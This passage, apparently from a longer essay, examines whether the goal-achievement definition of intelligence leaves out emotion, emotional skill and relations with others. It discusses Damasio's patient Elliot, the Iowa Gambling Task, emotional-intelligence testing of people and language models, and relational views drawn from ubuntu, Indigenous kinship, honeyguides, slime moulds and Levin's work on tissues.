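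Damasio admits that he paid so much attention to Elliot's intelligence that he overlooked Elliot's emotions. Elliot described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio felt he was suffering more than Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that such things had once moved him and no longer did. Damasio sums up his condition as "to know but not to feel". He reports the same combination of bad decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients with similar damage whom his group studied. A neurologist at Columbia University had described a similar case in 1932, a stockbroker who could still play a good game of checkers after his operation. The stockbroker kept planning his return to work but never carried out even the simplest of his plans.

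Damasio's explanation, the somatic-marker hypothesis, is that when a person considers an option, past experience produces a bodily feeling that marks it as good or bad. Suppose Maria thinks of opening a second restaurant with a man who has gone bankrupt twice. She gets a sinking feeling in her stomach and drops the idea before working out any figures. In Damasio's view, Elliot lacked such feelings, so he could list his options but none of them stood out.

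However, the damage might have impaired Elliot's feelings and his decision-making separately, and Damasio allows that Elliot may also have had trouble keeping his options in mind long enough to choose. Damasio also does not claim that feelings always help. Patients are more likely to choose a treatment if they hear that 90% of people who had it are alive five years later than if they hear that 10% are dead, and physicians make the same mistake.

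Elliot is an awkward case for Bostrom's wording of the goal-achievement definition, because in the laboratory he showed most of the skill at prediction and means-ends reasoning that Bostrom calls intelligence. Legg and Hutter's wording handles him better because they look only at results across many environments, and Elliot's results at work, in business and in marriage were terrible. They would say that the tumour made him less intelligent. If it did so by taking away his feelings, those feelings had contributed to his intelligence. In *Brain Building*, an online discussion of how to define intelligence, one contributor uses Elliot's story against AI researchers who want to leave emotion out, and concludes that "Intelligence without judgement is not very smart", which Legg and Hutter could accept.

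### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, wanted a laboratory test that patients with this damage would fail. They gave each player a $2,000 loan in play money and asked them to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card paid something, and some also carried a penalty. Players didn't know the amounts in advance, or that the game would stop after 100 cards.

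| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At this rate, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose the loan and owe another $500. A player who stuck to C and D would make $2,500.

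The players were seven patients with ventromedial damage, nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 44 healthy people. One of the seven was E.V.R., who is almost certainly Elliot. The healthy players tried every deck, went back to A and B for a while, and then gradually moved to C and D. The patients with damage elsewhere did about as well, although several had poor memories. The ventromedial patients kept returning to A and B. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but then went back to it. E.V.R. did not improve when he repeated the game over the following months, but healthy players did.

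These patients might have been too keen on winning, or indifferent to losing. Bechara and colleagues therefore tried a reversed version, in which the penalties came immediately and the rewards came later. The immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the later rewards did, so the researchers concluded that the patients ignored future consequences, whether good or bad. Healthy players were presumably not calculating what each deck earned or lost, because even people with superior memories and IQs, who tried to keep track of the penalties aloud, could not do it.

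### What the players knew

If healthy players don't calculate, a feeling might guide them. Damasio's group tested this in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They measured the players' sweating, a sign of arousal, and asked them at intervals what they knew about the game. According to India Environment Portal's *The best guide*, a press account, all ten healthy players had a hunch by about card 50 that decks A and B were riskier, and sweated when they considered taking a card from them. By card 80, seven could explain how to win. The other three never could, but still chose well. The patients with ventromedial damage never had a hunch or sweated in anticipation, and some kept choosing badly even after working out which decks were bad.

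Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players know more than they reveal when asked vague questions. They repeated the experiment with 20 people, using the original questions. They asked another 20 to rate each deck, give reasons and estimate what they would win or lose over ten cards. When these players chose well, they could nearly always say enough to justify their choice. One player seemed to be an exception, but he had lost $1,250 on deck B for the second time at card 30 and seems to have picked decks at random after that, so he sometimes chose well by luck.

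Damasio's group replied in 2005 that emotion can also guide conscious decisions, so players' early knowledge of which decks were bad doesn't refute their hypothesis. Maia and McClelland answered that they had claimed only to show that this knowledge was a simpler explanation of healthy players' choices, not to refute the hypothesis. They seem to be right about healthy players. The patients who chose decks they knew were bad are better evidence for Damasio, because knowledge alone didn't lead them to choose well.

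Other studies have cast doubt on the sweating result. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured sweating throughout the game and every ten cards asked players what they knew. The players did well, and most began to show partial knowledge at around card 20. But they did not at any stage sweat more before choosing from the bad decks than from the good ones. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a different task, in which the odds changed over time, and several tests of skin responses also failed to support the hypothesis.

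Healthy players are not even very good at the game. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted the cards that Maia and McClelland's 40 players took from each deck. In the group asked the original questions, the average player took 27 cards from B but only 14 from A, although both decks lose the same amount in the long run. Nine in ten cards from B win money without a penalty, and people apparently like winning often. Players in both groups still took about 60% of their cards from the good decks, so Chiu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is probably no such thing as a foresighted strategy under uncertainty.

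The patients may have trouble changing their minds about what pays, rather than the problem Damasio proposed. The bad decks look better at first because they pay more and the heavy losses come later, so players have to give up an early preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage played normally. Elliot did switch rules easily in the card-sorting test, but he had no money to win or lose there.

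So the somatic-marker hypothesis is poorly supported as an explanation of how healthy people win this game, and unproven as an explanation of what went wrong with Elliot. Even if it is right about people, other agents might not need emotions to achieve their goals. According to the hypothesis, the markers help because they attach a value to each option. A chess program also attaches a value to each position it considers, and few people suppose that it has emotions.

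### Emotional intelligence

Feelings are one thing, and skill in dealing with them is another. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a research topic in 1990, and by 1997 they had divided it into four abilities:

- Perceiving emotions: Maria can see from her brother's face that he is sad, although he says he is fine.
- Using emotions to help with thinking: she plans new menus when she is cheerful and checks the accounts when she is in a more sober mood.
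- Understanding emotions: she knows that grief can turn into anger, and that a well-meant joke may make it worse.
- Managing emotions: she calms down before she talks to him, and then persuades him to come for a walk.

A test of these abilities needs right answers. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) includes an example. You have just finished an important project, and you are irritated because your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You have to pick two of four thoughts: that you should have been better organised, that bosses are never fully satisfied, that the client was very positive, or that your boss is always unfair and you should consider quitting. Two are helpful ways to regulate emotion, evidently the ones about bosses in general and the happy client. In the other two,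 you blame yourself or your boss. You get one point for choosing both helpful thoughts, half a point for one, and nothing for neither.

The scoring is reasonable if the aim is to feel less irritated. But if you did neglect your other work, thinking about being better organised might do you good.

Emotional intelligence tests differ in how their designers determine the correct answers. Some rely on experts, and others on a psychological theory about which situations cause which emotions. The test that Mayer, Salovey and David Caruso published in 2002 can be scored by consensus. If 60% of a large sample choose an answer, anyone who gives that answer gets 0.60. This is a strange way to find exceptional people, because someone who notices what most of us miss will lose marks for it.

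### School and work

Daniel Goleman's bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* (1995) made the idea famous and made strong claims for it. He also stretched it to include traits such as self-control and persistence. Many questionnaires now mix these traits with the original abilities, so the evidence on emotional intelligence depends on what the researchers measured.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Carolyn MacCann and colleagues covered more than 42,000 students. Academic performance correlated at 0.24 with tests of emotional ability, 0.12 with people's ratings of their own emotional abilities, and 0.19 with the mixed questionnaires. The ability tests accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance, but much of that overlapped with IQ and personality. Once the researchers allowed for both, the tests accounted for only another 1.7%. When analyzed separately, the abilities to understand and to manage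 emotions each added nearly 4%.

The results for work look similar at first. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2011) found that the various kinds of measure correlated with job performance at between 0.24 and 0.30, after correcting for measurement error. But Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman (2010) found that the ability tests added very little to IQ and personality in predicting performance across jobs in general. The tests helped in jobs that require people to manage their feelings, such as customer service, but in other jobs people with high scores did slightly worse. Joseph, Newman and others (2015) later showed that the mixed questionnaires, which had seemed to predict more, owed this advantage to other things they measure, such as conscientiousness and self-confidence. After allowing for these, the questionnaires' correlation with job performance fell from 0.29 to about zero.

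Emotional ability therefore probably helps people achieve some of their goals, though much less than its admirers claimed in the 1990s. Grades and supervisors' ratings may not be the best measures of its benefits, since neither would reflect Maria's skill in dealing with her brother's grief.

### Whether it is an intelligence

In 1999 the psychologists Mayer, Caruso and Salovey set three standards for an intelligence and argued that emotional intelligence met them all. An intelligence should consist of mental abilities rather than preferred ways of behaving. Those abilities should be related to one another and to existing kinds of intelligence without being the same. They should also grow with age and experience.

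Many specialists in mental measurement now accept a cautious version of this claim for the ability tests but not for the questionnaires. In a 2014 study, MacCann, Joseph, Newman and Richard Roberts gave 688 college students a wide range of tests and found that emotional intelligence fitted in as one more broad ability, at the same level as visual processing or reasoning about new problems. A 2018 revision of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities, lists it only as a tentative addition.

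The second standard is the hardest to meet. Schlegel and colleagues gave existing tests of emotional intelligence to five groups of British and American adults, 467 people in all. On average, the tests correlated only slightly more with one another (0.32) than with a vocabulary test (0.24). This is partly because most of them are not very reliable. Answers to different questions in the same test often fail to agree, which weakens every correlation. But the results don't suggest one strong ability that a short test can easily identify.

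In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner argued that people have several fairly independent intelligences. He listed linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligences, as well as an interpersonal one for understanding others and an intrapersonal one for understanding oneself. He later added a naturalistic intelligence for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. His evidence included brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare another, and prodigies who are brilliant in only one field.

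Teachers liked Gardner's theory much more than psychometricians did. The psychometricians' main objection is that people who do well in one kind of mental test tend to do well in others, which should not happen if the intelligences are independent. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Scores on the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests were substantially correlated. Scores on the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests were less so, but the researchers thought these tests partly measured something other than mental ability. Gardner replied that most such tests rely on language and logic whatever they claim to measure, which would explain why the scores correlate. His criticism of the tests is reasonable, but other people cannot check his theory until someone builds better ones,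 and he has shown little interest in doing so.

The dispute matters less to the goal-achievement definition than it might seem, because Gardner also defined an intelligence in terms of achievement. He described it as an ability to solve problems or create products that a culture values, and he wanted to widen the range of achievements that count. Legg and Hutter also want a wide range, though they would object to letting a culture choose it.

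### Language models take the tests

*The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* distinguishes two ways a machine might acquire emotional skill. Engineers can train a system for one task, such as recognising emotions in faces, or the skill can emerge in a general model that learned from large amounts of text. The second way has worked surprisingly well. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) reported that chatbots could beat people at judging how to behave in social situations.

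Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Microsoft's Copilot 365, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1). Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the models' results with those of the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them.

| Test | What the test taker has to do | People | Models |
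|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in distress | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Mostly, say what someone in a given situation would feel | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Identify two emotions from a description | 67% | 85% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Regulation) | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own emotion | 56% | 86% |
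| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Management) | Decide how to respond to a colleague's or client's emotion | 45% | 75% |
| **Average** | | **56%** | **81%** |

The weakest model averaged 76%. Questions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, with a correlation of 0.46.

The models may have seen some of the questions before, because the full lists for three of the tests are online. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the models did best on the test of regulating one's own emotions, and copyright prevents the researchers from printing those questions. The human scores are a more serious problem, because they came mainly from students in Australia and Switzerland. The adults whom Schlegel and colleagues later recruited scored 69% on a short version of the first test, while the students had scored 52% on the long version. Scores on tests of different lengths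 are not strictly comparable, but the gap between machines and people may be smaller than the table suggests.

ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. On average, people found them about as hard as the originals, scoring 63% on the new tests and 62% on the old ones. But difficulty varied widely among the new tests. People scored 93% on the new version of the first test, which was far too easy, and only 47% on the new test of blended emotions. A separate group of 434 people judged 88% of the new scenarios not very similar to any original, so the model was mostly doing more than rewording questions it had seen.

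Answering a test question about emotion is easier than comforting a real person, because the tests supply all the relevant information and a short list of answers. The tests also reflect Western ideas about emotion. Small changes in wording can affect a model's performance too. In *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*, GPT-3.5 did much better than chance on questions about what people would feel, but its score depended on the prompt, including whether the model first had to assess the situation. The 2024 models are now old. Schlegel and colleagues expect that later ones may do even better, but warn that a change in training could also make them worse.

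A model does have one advantage over Maria, which is that it can perform at its best every time. After a fourteen-hour day she may snap at her brother, although she would have chosen the right answer on a test. Schlegel and colleagues point out that people's performance varies with mood and fatigue, and that people sometimes misread others because they would rather not know.

### Skill without care

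These results make it hard to say that the goal-achievement definition leaves out emotional intelligence. In the first test, people choose the "most effective" action for someone, which is instrumental rationality applied to feelings. So of the three complaints critics may mean by "leaves out", the one about missing abilities is weak here. A critic can still object to a test with no emotional questions, but the machines people use would do quite well on such questions.

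Emotional skill also serves bad goals as easily as good ones. Stéphane Côté and colleagues found in 2011 that people who knew more about regulating emotions behaved more generously if they had a strong moral identity. They also found that manipulative people who knew more about regulating emotions did more to embarrass and undermine their colleagues. The spiteful neighbour who wants to ruin Maria's dinner would benefit from knowing what upsets her.

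Elliot kept most of this knowledge, but he no longer got upset by a burning house or enjoyed things he used to love. No test of emotional intelligence scores these reactions. Schlegel and colleagues make a similar distinction between cognitive empathy, which is accurate reasoning about emotions, and affective empathy, which is feeling with someone. They attribute only cognitive empathy to language models.

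There is a good case that feeling and caring are not abilities. Maria can read her brother's face well or badly, can practise doing it, and can decide not to do it, but she doesn't decide to be moved by his grief. If she could make herself feel moved whenever it was useful, he would have reason to doubt that she was. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished capacities, which are what someone can do, from tendencies, which are what someone regularly does when the occasion arises. Caring is more like a tendency, because a man doesn't care about his sister if he could care about her but never does.

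Caring also plays a different part in decisions than skill does, because it can give people their final goals. Harry Frankfurt wrote in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable to losses, because what harms it harms them too. Maria's brother's happiness is one of her final goals because she cares about him. Caring about him doesn't give her the skill to cheer him up, and only that kind of skill counts as intelligence under the goal-achievement definition.

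If caring isn't an ability, the definition isn't wrong to leave it out, however poor a life without it would be. People say that Elliot was unable to feel, but this doesn't show that feeling is an ability, since a vaccinated child is unable to catch measles and catching measles isn't an ability.

Critics can find a better argument in Aristotle, who thought that feelings could be right or wrong, and that a good person gets angry with the right people, at the right time and to the right degree. Some philosophers now treat emotions as a kind of perception. On this view, Maria's sorrow is how she perceives what her brother has lost, and someone who knew all the facts but felt nothing would not fully understand them. Feeling would then be part of understanding, which most psychologists count as part of intelligence.

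This view is plausible, but it doesn't easily settle the dispute in the critics' favor. If Elliot's lack of feeling kept him from understanding something, this may have affected how he treated his wife and his savings, and Legg and Hutter's measure would reflect the results. If the gap in understanding didn't affect anything he did, the critics are relying on an intuition like Searle's about the man in the Chinese room, which their opponents can reject. Ordinary usage doesn't help the critics much either. Damasio says that Elliot was neither stupid nor ignorant, though he often acted as if he were, and most people would probably sooner call such a man cold than unintelligent.

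Someone who needs comfort may still care whether the one giving it feels anything. Schlegel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which raters found ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions more empathetic than physicians' answers. They think many uses of AI don't require it to feel, since good advice and attentive replies can make people feel understood. The Vatican, which denies that AI has empathy, would presumably say that such people are mistaken about what they are receiving. Maria's brother might be content with kind words from a program. But if he learned that his sister had felt nothing that evening and had only chosen the most effective thing to say, he would probably be hurt, even though her words had comforted him.

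## Relations with other people and with nature

In the formal model of goal achievement, everything outside the agent belongs to the environment. If Maria is the agent, her brother is part of the environment, as are the weather and the price of fish. Some critics object on ethical grounds that this model invites people to treat one another and the living world as material for their own goals. Others object that it places intelligence inside one being, whereas they think intelligence is exercised between beings.

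### The line around the agent

It is unfair to criticize Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence for assuming that agents are selfish, because they set no limits on what an environment can reward. An agent may earn its reward by making other people happy.

But even a kind agent relates oddly to other people in this model. Suppose Maria's brother tells her he doesn't want cheering up and would rather she visited a grave with him. To the agent, his words are one more observation. They change what earns reward only if whoever specified the environment arranged for that beforehand. In ordinary life, he has a say in what they do together. They can agree on an aim that neither had before they talked, and he can complain if she drops it.

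Game theorists treat other people as agents with their own aims, but their standard models assume that players have settled preferences before they interact. Relational critics doubt that this is true of people.

### Persons through other persons

People usually explain "ubuntu", a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, with a saying that translates as "a person is a person through other persons". The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied the idea to AI in a 2020 paper for a human rights centre at Harvard. According to his abstract in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, AI has depended on the traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. He argues that this view has always gone together with excluding some people from full personhood, through colonialism, racism and sexism. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains the alternative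 view that the way people try to bring out the relations between human beings marks them as persons.

Nelson Mandela describes a practice of this kind in *Long Walk to Freedom* (1994). As a boy he watched the regent of the Thembu people hold meetings at which any man could speak, often to criticise the regent himself. The regent listened all day and spoke only at the end. If the men could not agree, they met again later, because they thought a majority should not crush a minority. Mandela adds that women did not have the same standing as men.

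The regent did very badly if judged by decisions per day. A defender of the goal-achievement definition would say that his goal was decisions that everyone would keep, and that he was quite good at getting them. That is true, but the men also came to be heard. If he had been able to predict perfectly what a meeting would decide and had announced it in advance, they would have had the same decision a day sooner and a good reason to be angry. The defender can add "and everyone is heard" to the goal, but only after learning from the men that it matters.

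In an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi accepts that building AI by seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

Ubuntu can also be little more than a slogan, but the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that it changes how consent to the use of data is analyzed. The usual liberal model treats privacy as a personal right, so a company may use someone's data once that person agrees. But if Maria sends her saliva to a genetic testing company, she also reveals a good deal about her brother, who did not agree. Some African scholars warn that the same reasoning can weaken people's protection, because if data about everyone belongs to nobody in particular, a company may feel free to take it.

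The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane also wants to replace a rational approach with a relational one. In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) objects that engineers treat shifting social problems as mathematical ones, and that the harm falls mostly on marginalised communities. She would start with the people a system is likely to hurt, and prioritise understanding them over predicting what they will do. She sees ethics as a habit rather than a method engineers can add at the end.

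In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a case that fits her argument, a program that selected patients in American hospitals for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

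The program predicted costs well. Anyone who had first asked Black patients how hospitals treated them might have guessed why costs were misleading. However, the researchers used statistics to find the fault, and choosing a better target would largely correct it. The case is good evidence for Birhane's advice about whom to ask, but it doesn't show that designers should stop thinking in terms of goals.

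### Kinship and knowledge of place

Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, extend relations well beyond people. They draw on Hawaiian, Plains Cree and Lakota traditions but insist that there is no single Indigenous theory of knowledge. They quote the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, for whom knowledge is a person's relationship with everything in creation. Such knowledge comes from a particular territory and should help people live well there.

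In a Hawaiian story, a stillborn child called Hāloa is buried, and the first taro plant grows from his body. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, looks after the plant, which feeds his descendants. Hawaiians pound taro into a paste called poi, and by custom nobody argues when poi is on the table.

An observer who divided the scene into agents and environment would see only people eating quietly. The custom may well be useful, since it keeps the peace and reminds everyone to look after the taro. But a family that kept it only for those reasons would no longer be treating the taro as a relative. Lewis and colleagues consider knowing how to behave towards a relative a form of understanding.

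The *huŋká*, the Lakota ceremony for making relatives, requires even more. It joins two people who may not be related by birth. A man who wants to take part should first consider whether he can provide the feasts, for which he gives all his possessions. The purpose of the ceremony is reciprocity, and giving up so much seems a rather inefficient way to get what one wants.

These traditions leave open some questions about who counts as kin. Plains Cree grammar divides things into animate and inanimate, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Co-author Archer Pechawis asked a dinner party of mostly Native friends whether AI systems could be kin. Most said no, some vehemently. One later explained that AI had so far been an exploitative, capitalist technology.

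Lewis continued this work with other colleagues in a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) think that Legg and Hutter come close to a relational view by making intelligence depend on how an agent and an environment interact. They object that Legg and Hutter still treat intelligence as something the agent has as a self-contained individual, and give much less weight to the culture and relations it was born into.

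In the formula, V is the reward that an agent can expect in one environment. V depends on both the agent and the environment, but the formula treats the sum over all environments as a property of the agent alone. A relational critic could accept V but reject the sum. On this view, Maria is good at running a kitchen with these people in this town, and there is no further fact about how intelligent she is in general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report a similar objection from disability advocates, who call standardised tests ableist because they leave out how disabled people can perform within a broader social context.

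Legg and Hutter had a good reason to add up an agent's performance across environments. They wanted to measure abilities that transfer from one environment to another, which matter a great deal for a machine that will work in many places. However, their measure gives almost no credit for knowing one place well. A farmer who can tell from the smell of the wind that her lower field will flood gets little credit for it, because her knowledge applies to one hillside among infinitely many environments.

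One group in the programme, which works on soil in Hawaiʻi, plans to build advice tools for farmers that combine soil science with Hawaiian practices of caring for land. Its members complain that existing tools are designed to extract as much as possible. They would say a farmer acts well if she gives back to the soil and leaves it richer for the next generation.

A defender of the definition would suggest rewarding the program for the health of the soil in fifty years. Lewis and colleagues sometimes talk this way too. They describe Indigenous ways of developing technology as "optimized for abundance rather than scarcity", and they want groups of AI systems to pursue "consensus-based goals". So much of the disagreement is about which goals to choose and who should choose them. The 2024 paper describes plans and doesn't yet report results. According to the programme's own site, Abundant Intelligences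 runs until February 2029 and leaves most of the technical work to its last two years, so it is too early to say whether its tools give better advice.

### Other creatures

In *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (Resilience, 2023), the writer Jeremy Lent says he believes that most AI theorists recognise only the analytical intelligence that IQ tests measure, which he calls conceptual intelligence. He contrasts it with animate intelligence, which people share with every living thing and which includes feelings, intuitions and bodily sensations. He wants people to combine the two, and mentions the Chinese word *tiren*, which means knowing something with the whole body and mind. Someone who knows bread dough in this way can feel when to stop kneading, even if they couldn't write down how.

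Lent expects people who attend to such signals to feel related to the rest of life and to stop treating nature as a resource. Perhaps some do, but a skilled whaler also knew his work with his whole body and still treated whales as a resource. If animate intelligence helps a baker make better bread, it already qualifies as intelligence under the goal-achievement definition.

Some of Lent's evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He writes that plants share resources as a community, a claim based partly on studies of fungi that link tree roots. Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field studies in 2023 and found that popular accounts and many scientific papers had claimed much more than the evidence supported.

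James Bridle, an artist who writes about technology, argues in *Ways of Being* (2022) that intelligence is something creatures do with their bodies, their surroundings and one another, and that people should learn to recognise it instead of ranking it. One of Bridle's examples is gibbons, which did badly when they had to pull in food with tools lying on the ground, because their long, hooked hands suit branches and are clumsy on a flat floor. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings that the gibbons had to pull, and they solved the problem. Beck had to learn how gibbons use their bodies in their surroundings before he could see what they were able to do.

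Adapting a test to the creature being tested is intelligent behavior by Bridle's standard. Legg and Hutter would agree that the old test was bad, since they made the same point about rats and smell, but they would still want the adapted test to produce a score.

Honey-hunters in Mozambique are a better example of intelligence between beings. A bird called the greater honeyguide eats beeswax and often knows where wild bees nest, but has trouble getting at the wax. Yao men have axes and smoke but don't know where the nests are. A hunter calls with a trill and a grunt, and the bird leads him from tree to tree. Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg (2016) walked through the bush playing recordings of this call or of other sounds. The call raised the chance of being guided by a bird from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of being shown a nest from 17% to 54%.

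The skill works less well elsewhere. Hadza hunters in Tanzania whistle to the same species, and Spottiswoode and Brian Wood reported in 2023 that the birds in each country respond much more readily to the local signal. A Yao hunter who moved to Tanzania would be just as clever but get less honey. Finding the nest depends on people and birds having learned each other's habits. Legg and Hutter can credit the hunter and the bird each with a share of the results, but neither score would show that they depend on each other.

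### Slime moulds

A honeyguide would do very badly under a definition of intelligence modelled on people, such as a list that includes abstract thought or a profile that includes mathematics. The goal-achievement definition covers far more of nature because it depends only on how well something acts. Lent relies on the same advantage when he defines intelligence as the ability to pick up information and use it for adaptive behaviour, so that plants and cells are included. His definition is close to the kind that relational critics object to.

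The best-known evidence that a creature without a brain can do something clever comes from the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which spreads as a single giant cell. Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth (2000) placed pieces of it throughout a maze with a floor of damp agar jelly and walls of dry plastic film, which the mould avoids. The pieces merged and filled the maze. The researchers then put food at two points, with four possible routes between them.

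Over the next hours the organism withdrew from the dead ends and usually left a single thick tube joining the two pieces of food. At one fork, where one branch was about 22% shorter than the other, the tube always followed the shorter branch. At the other fork, where the branches differed by only about 2%, the tube followed each about equally often. The researchers called this a primitive intelligence because a short tube helps the organism feed efficiently.

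Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues (2010) gave the slime mould a harder task. They laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the towns around Tokyo and put the mould where Tokyo would be. In some runs they shone light on the areas that stood for mountains and water, because the mould avoids light. It spread over the whole area and then thinned out into a network of tubes, which the researchers compared with the real railways. The two networks had similar total lengths and similar average distances between towns. The railways were sturdier, since a single broken link would cut off part of the rail network in 4% of cases, compared with about 14% for the network that the mould grew under light.

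Tero and colleagues also showed how such a network could arise. In their model, a tube that carries a lot of fluid gets wider, and one that carries little shrinks and disappears. Nothing in the model represents a map, a town or a plan. Like skilled coping, this process fits Legg and Hutter's wording of the definition better than Bostrom's.

### Levin's cells and tissues

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, applies the idea of goals to parts of bodies. In "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere" (2022), he follows the psychologist William James, who thought the mark of a mind is reaching a fixed end by varying means. James contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card forever, but Romeo finds a way around or over a wall to reach Juliet.

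Levin thinks that tissues behave more like Romeo. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have unusually large cells, and they build a kidney tubule of normal width from fewer cells. If the cells are big enough, a single cell bends round to form the tubule. In 2012 Levin's laboratory produced tadpoles with misshapen faces. Over the following months, their jaws and gill structures moved along unusual paths to more normal positions and took on more normal shapes. A fixed series of movements would have left the faces misshapen, so Levin describes the tissue as working towards a target.

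His laboratory also changed the target by briefly blocking electrical communication between the cells of a cut flatworm. Some of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had altered their genes.

In Levin's account, the boundary of an agent can change. A single cell's goals concern its own chemistry over a short time, but cells that exchange signals can pursue much larger goals, such as forming a complete face. He describes cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell that loses contact with its neighbours returns to the goals of a single cell and the rest of the body becomes its environment. Relational critics might welcome this account because it treats the individual as a product of relations.

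Many people will feel that this stretches the word "goal" too far. A river also flows round obstacles to the sea, and nobody thinks it wants to get there. Levin answers that goals come in degrees, and that experiments should decide which systems we describe as having them. To change how a clock behaves, a mechanic has to rewire it, but we can reset a thermostat or train a dog with rewards. Like Sutton, Levin thinks talk of goals is justified where it is useful, which for him means that it suggests experiments that work. The flatworms give him some support, but Tero's slime-mould model supports the objection, because it predicts the network without using the idea of a goal.

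Heylighen (2026) draws a clearer boundary in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Rivers and billiard balls have no goals because they do nothing to counteract disturbances. A plant grows deeper roots in a drought, but a river does nothing to find more water. Like Jaeger and colleagues, Heylighen starts from the fact that living things have something at stake. He adds that natural selection has equipped them to respond to signs of what will help or harm their survival, so an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The slime mould qualifies because it has to eat to survive, while a thermostat does not because it has nothing of its own to lose, even though it counteracts disturbances.

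This line is sensible, but it does little to connect Maria with the slime mould. The definition includes more of nature than a human-centred one does, but it includes other creatures as fellow achievers of goals, whereas Lewis and colleagues wanted to treat them as relatives.

### What intelligence is and how people ought to use it

The relational claim may be about what intelligence is. Its most modest version is that people become intelligent only through others, who teach them to speak, count and cook. This is certainly true, but it doesn't make intelligence a relation, just as height isn't a relation even though it depends on eating well in childhood.

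A bolder version is that some intelligence belongs to pairs or groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others. A group's performance across tasks was only weakly related to its members' intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's feelings and how evenly they shared the talking. If some intelligence does belong to groups, testing people one at a time misses it. But the goal-achievement definition can treat the group as the agent, just as Levin treats a collection of cells as one, and Woolley and colleagues themselves measured intelligence by success at tasks.

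The strongest version of the relational criticism holds that no boundary can be drawn around any agent, large or small. This version avoids that reply but creates a serious problem, because nobody could then call the regent wise or the designers of a hospital program obtuse. Relational critics often make such judgements, and they should.

Alternatively, the claim may be about how people should use intelligence. Mhlambi's call for patience and Birhane's concern for those a system harms both fit this reading. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, the Lakota co-author, Suzanne Kite, goes further, saying that Lakota thought makes it irrelevant which beings "display enough intelligence to deserve relationships". If people owe respect to a stone whether or not it is intelligent, then redefining intelligence to include the stone doesn't change what they owe it.

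On this reading, the goal-achievement definition isn't false, because it was never meant to tell anyone how to treat other beings. Its critics need ethical arguments, and they have some good ones. To blame the definition for bad conduct, they also need evidence that people who accept it treat others worse. So far they have offered mostly history and plausible connections, including Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' prediction about what engineers will build.

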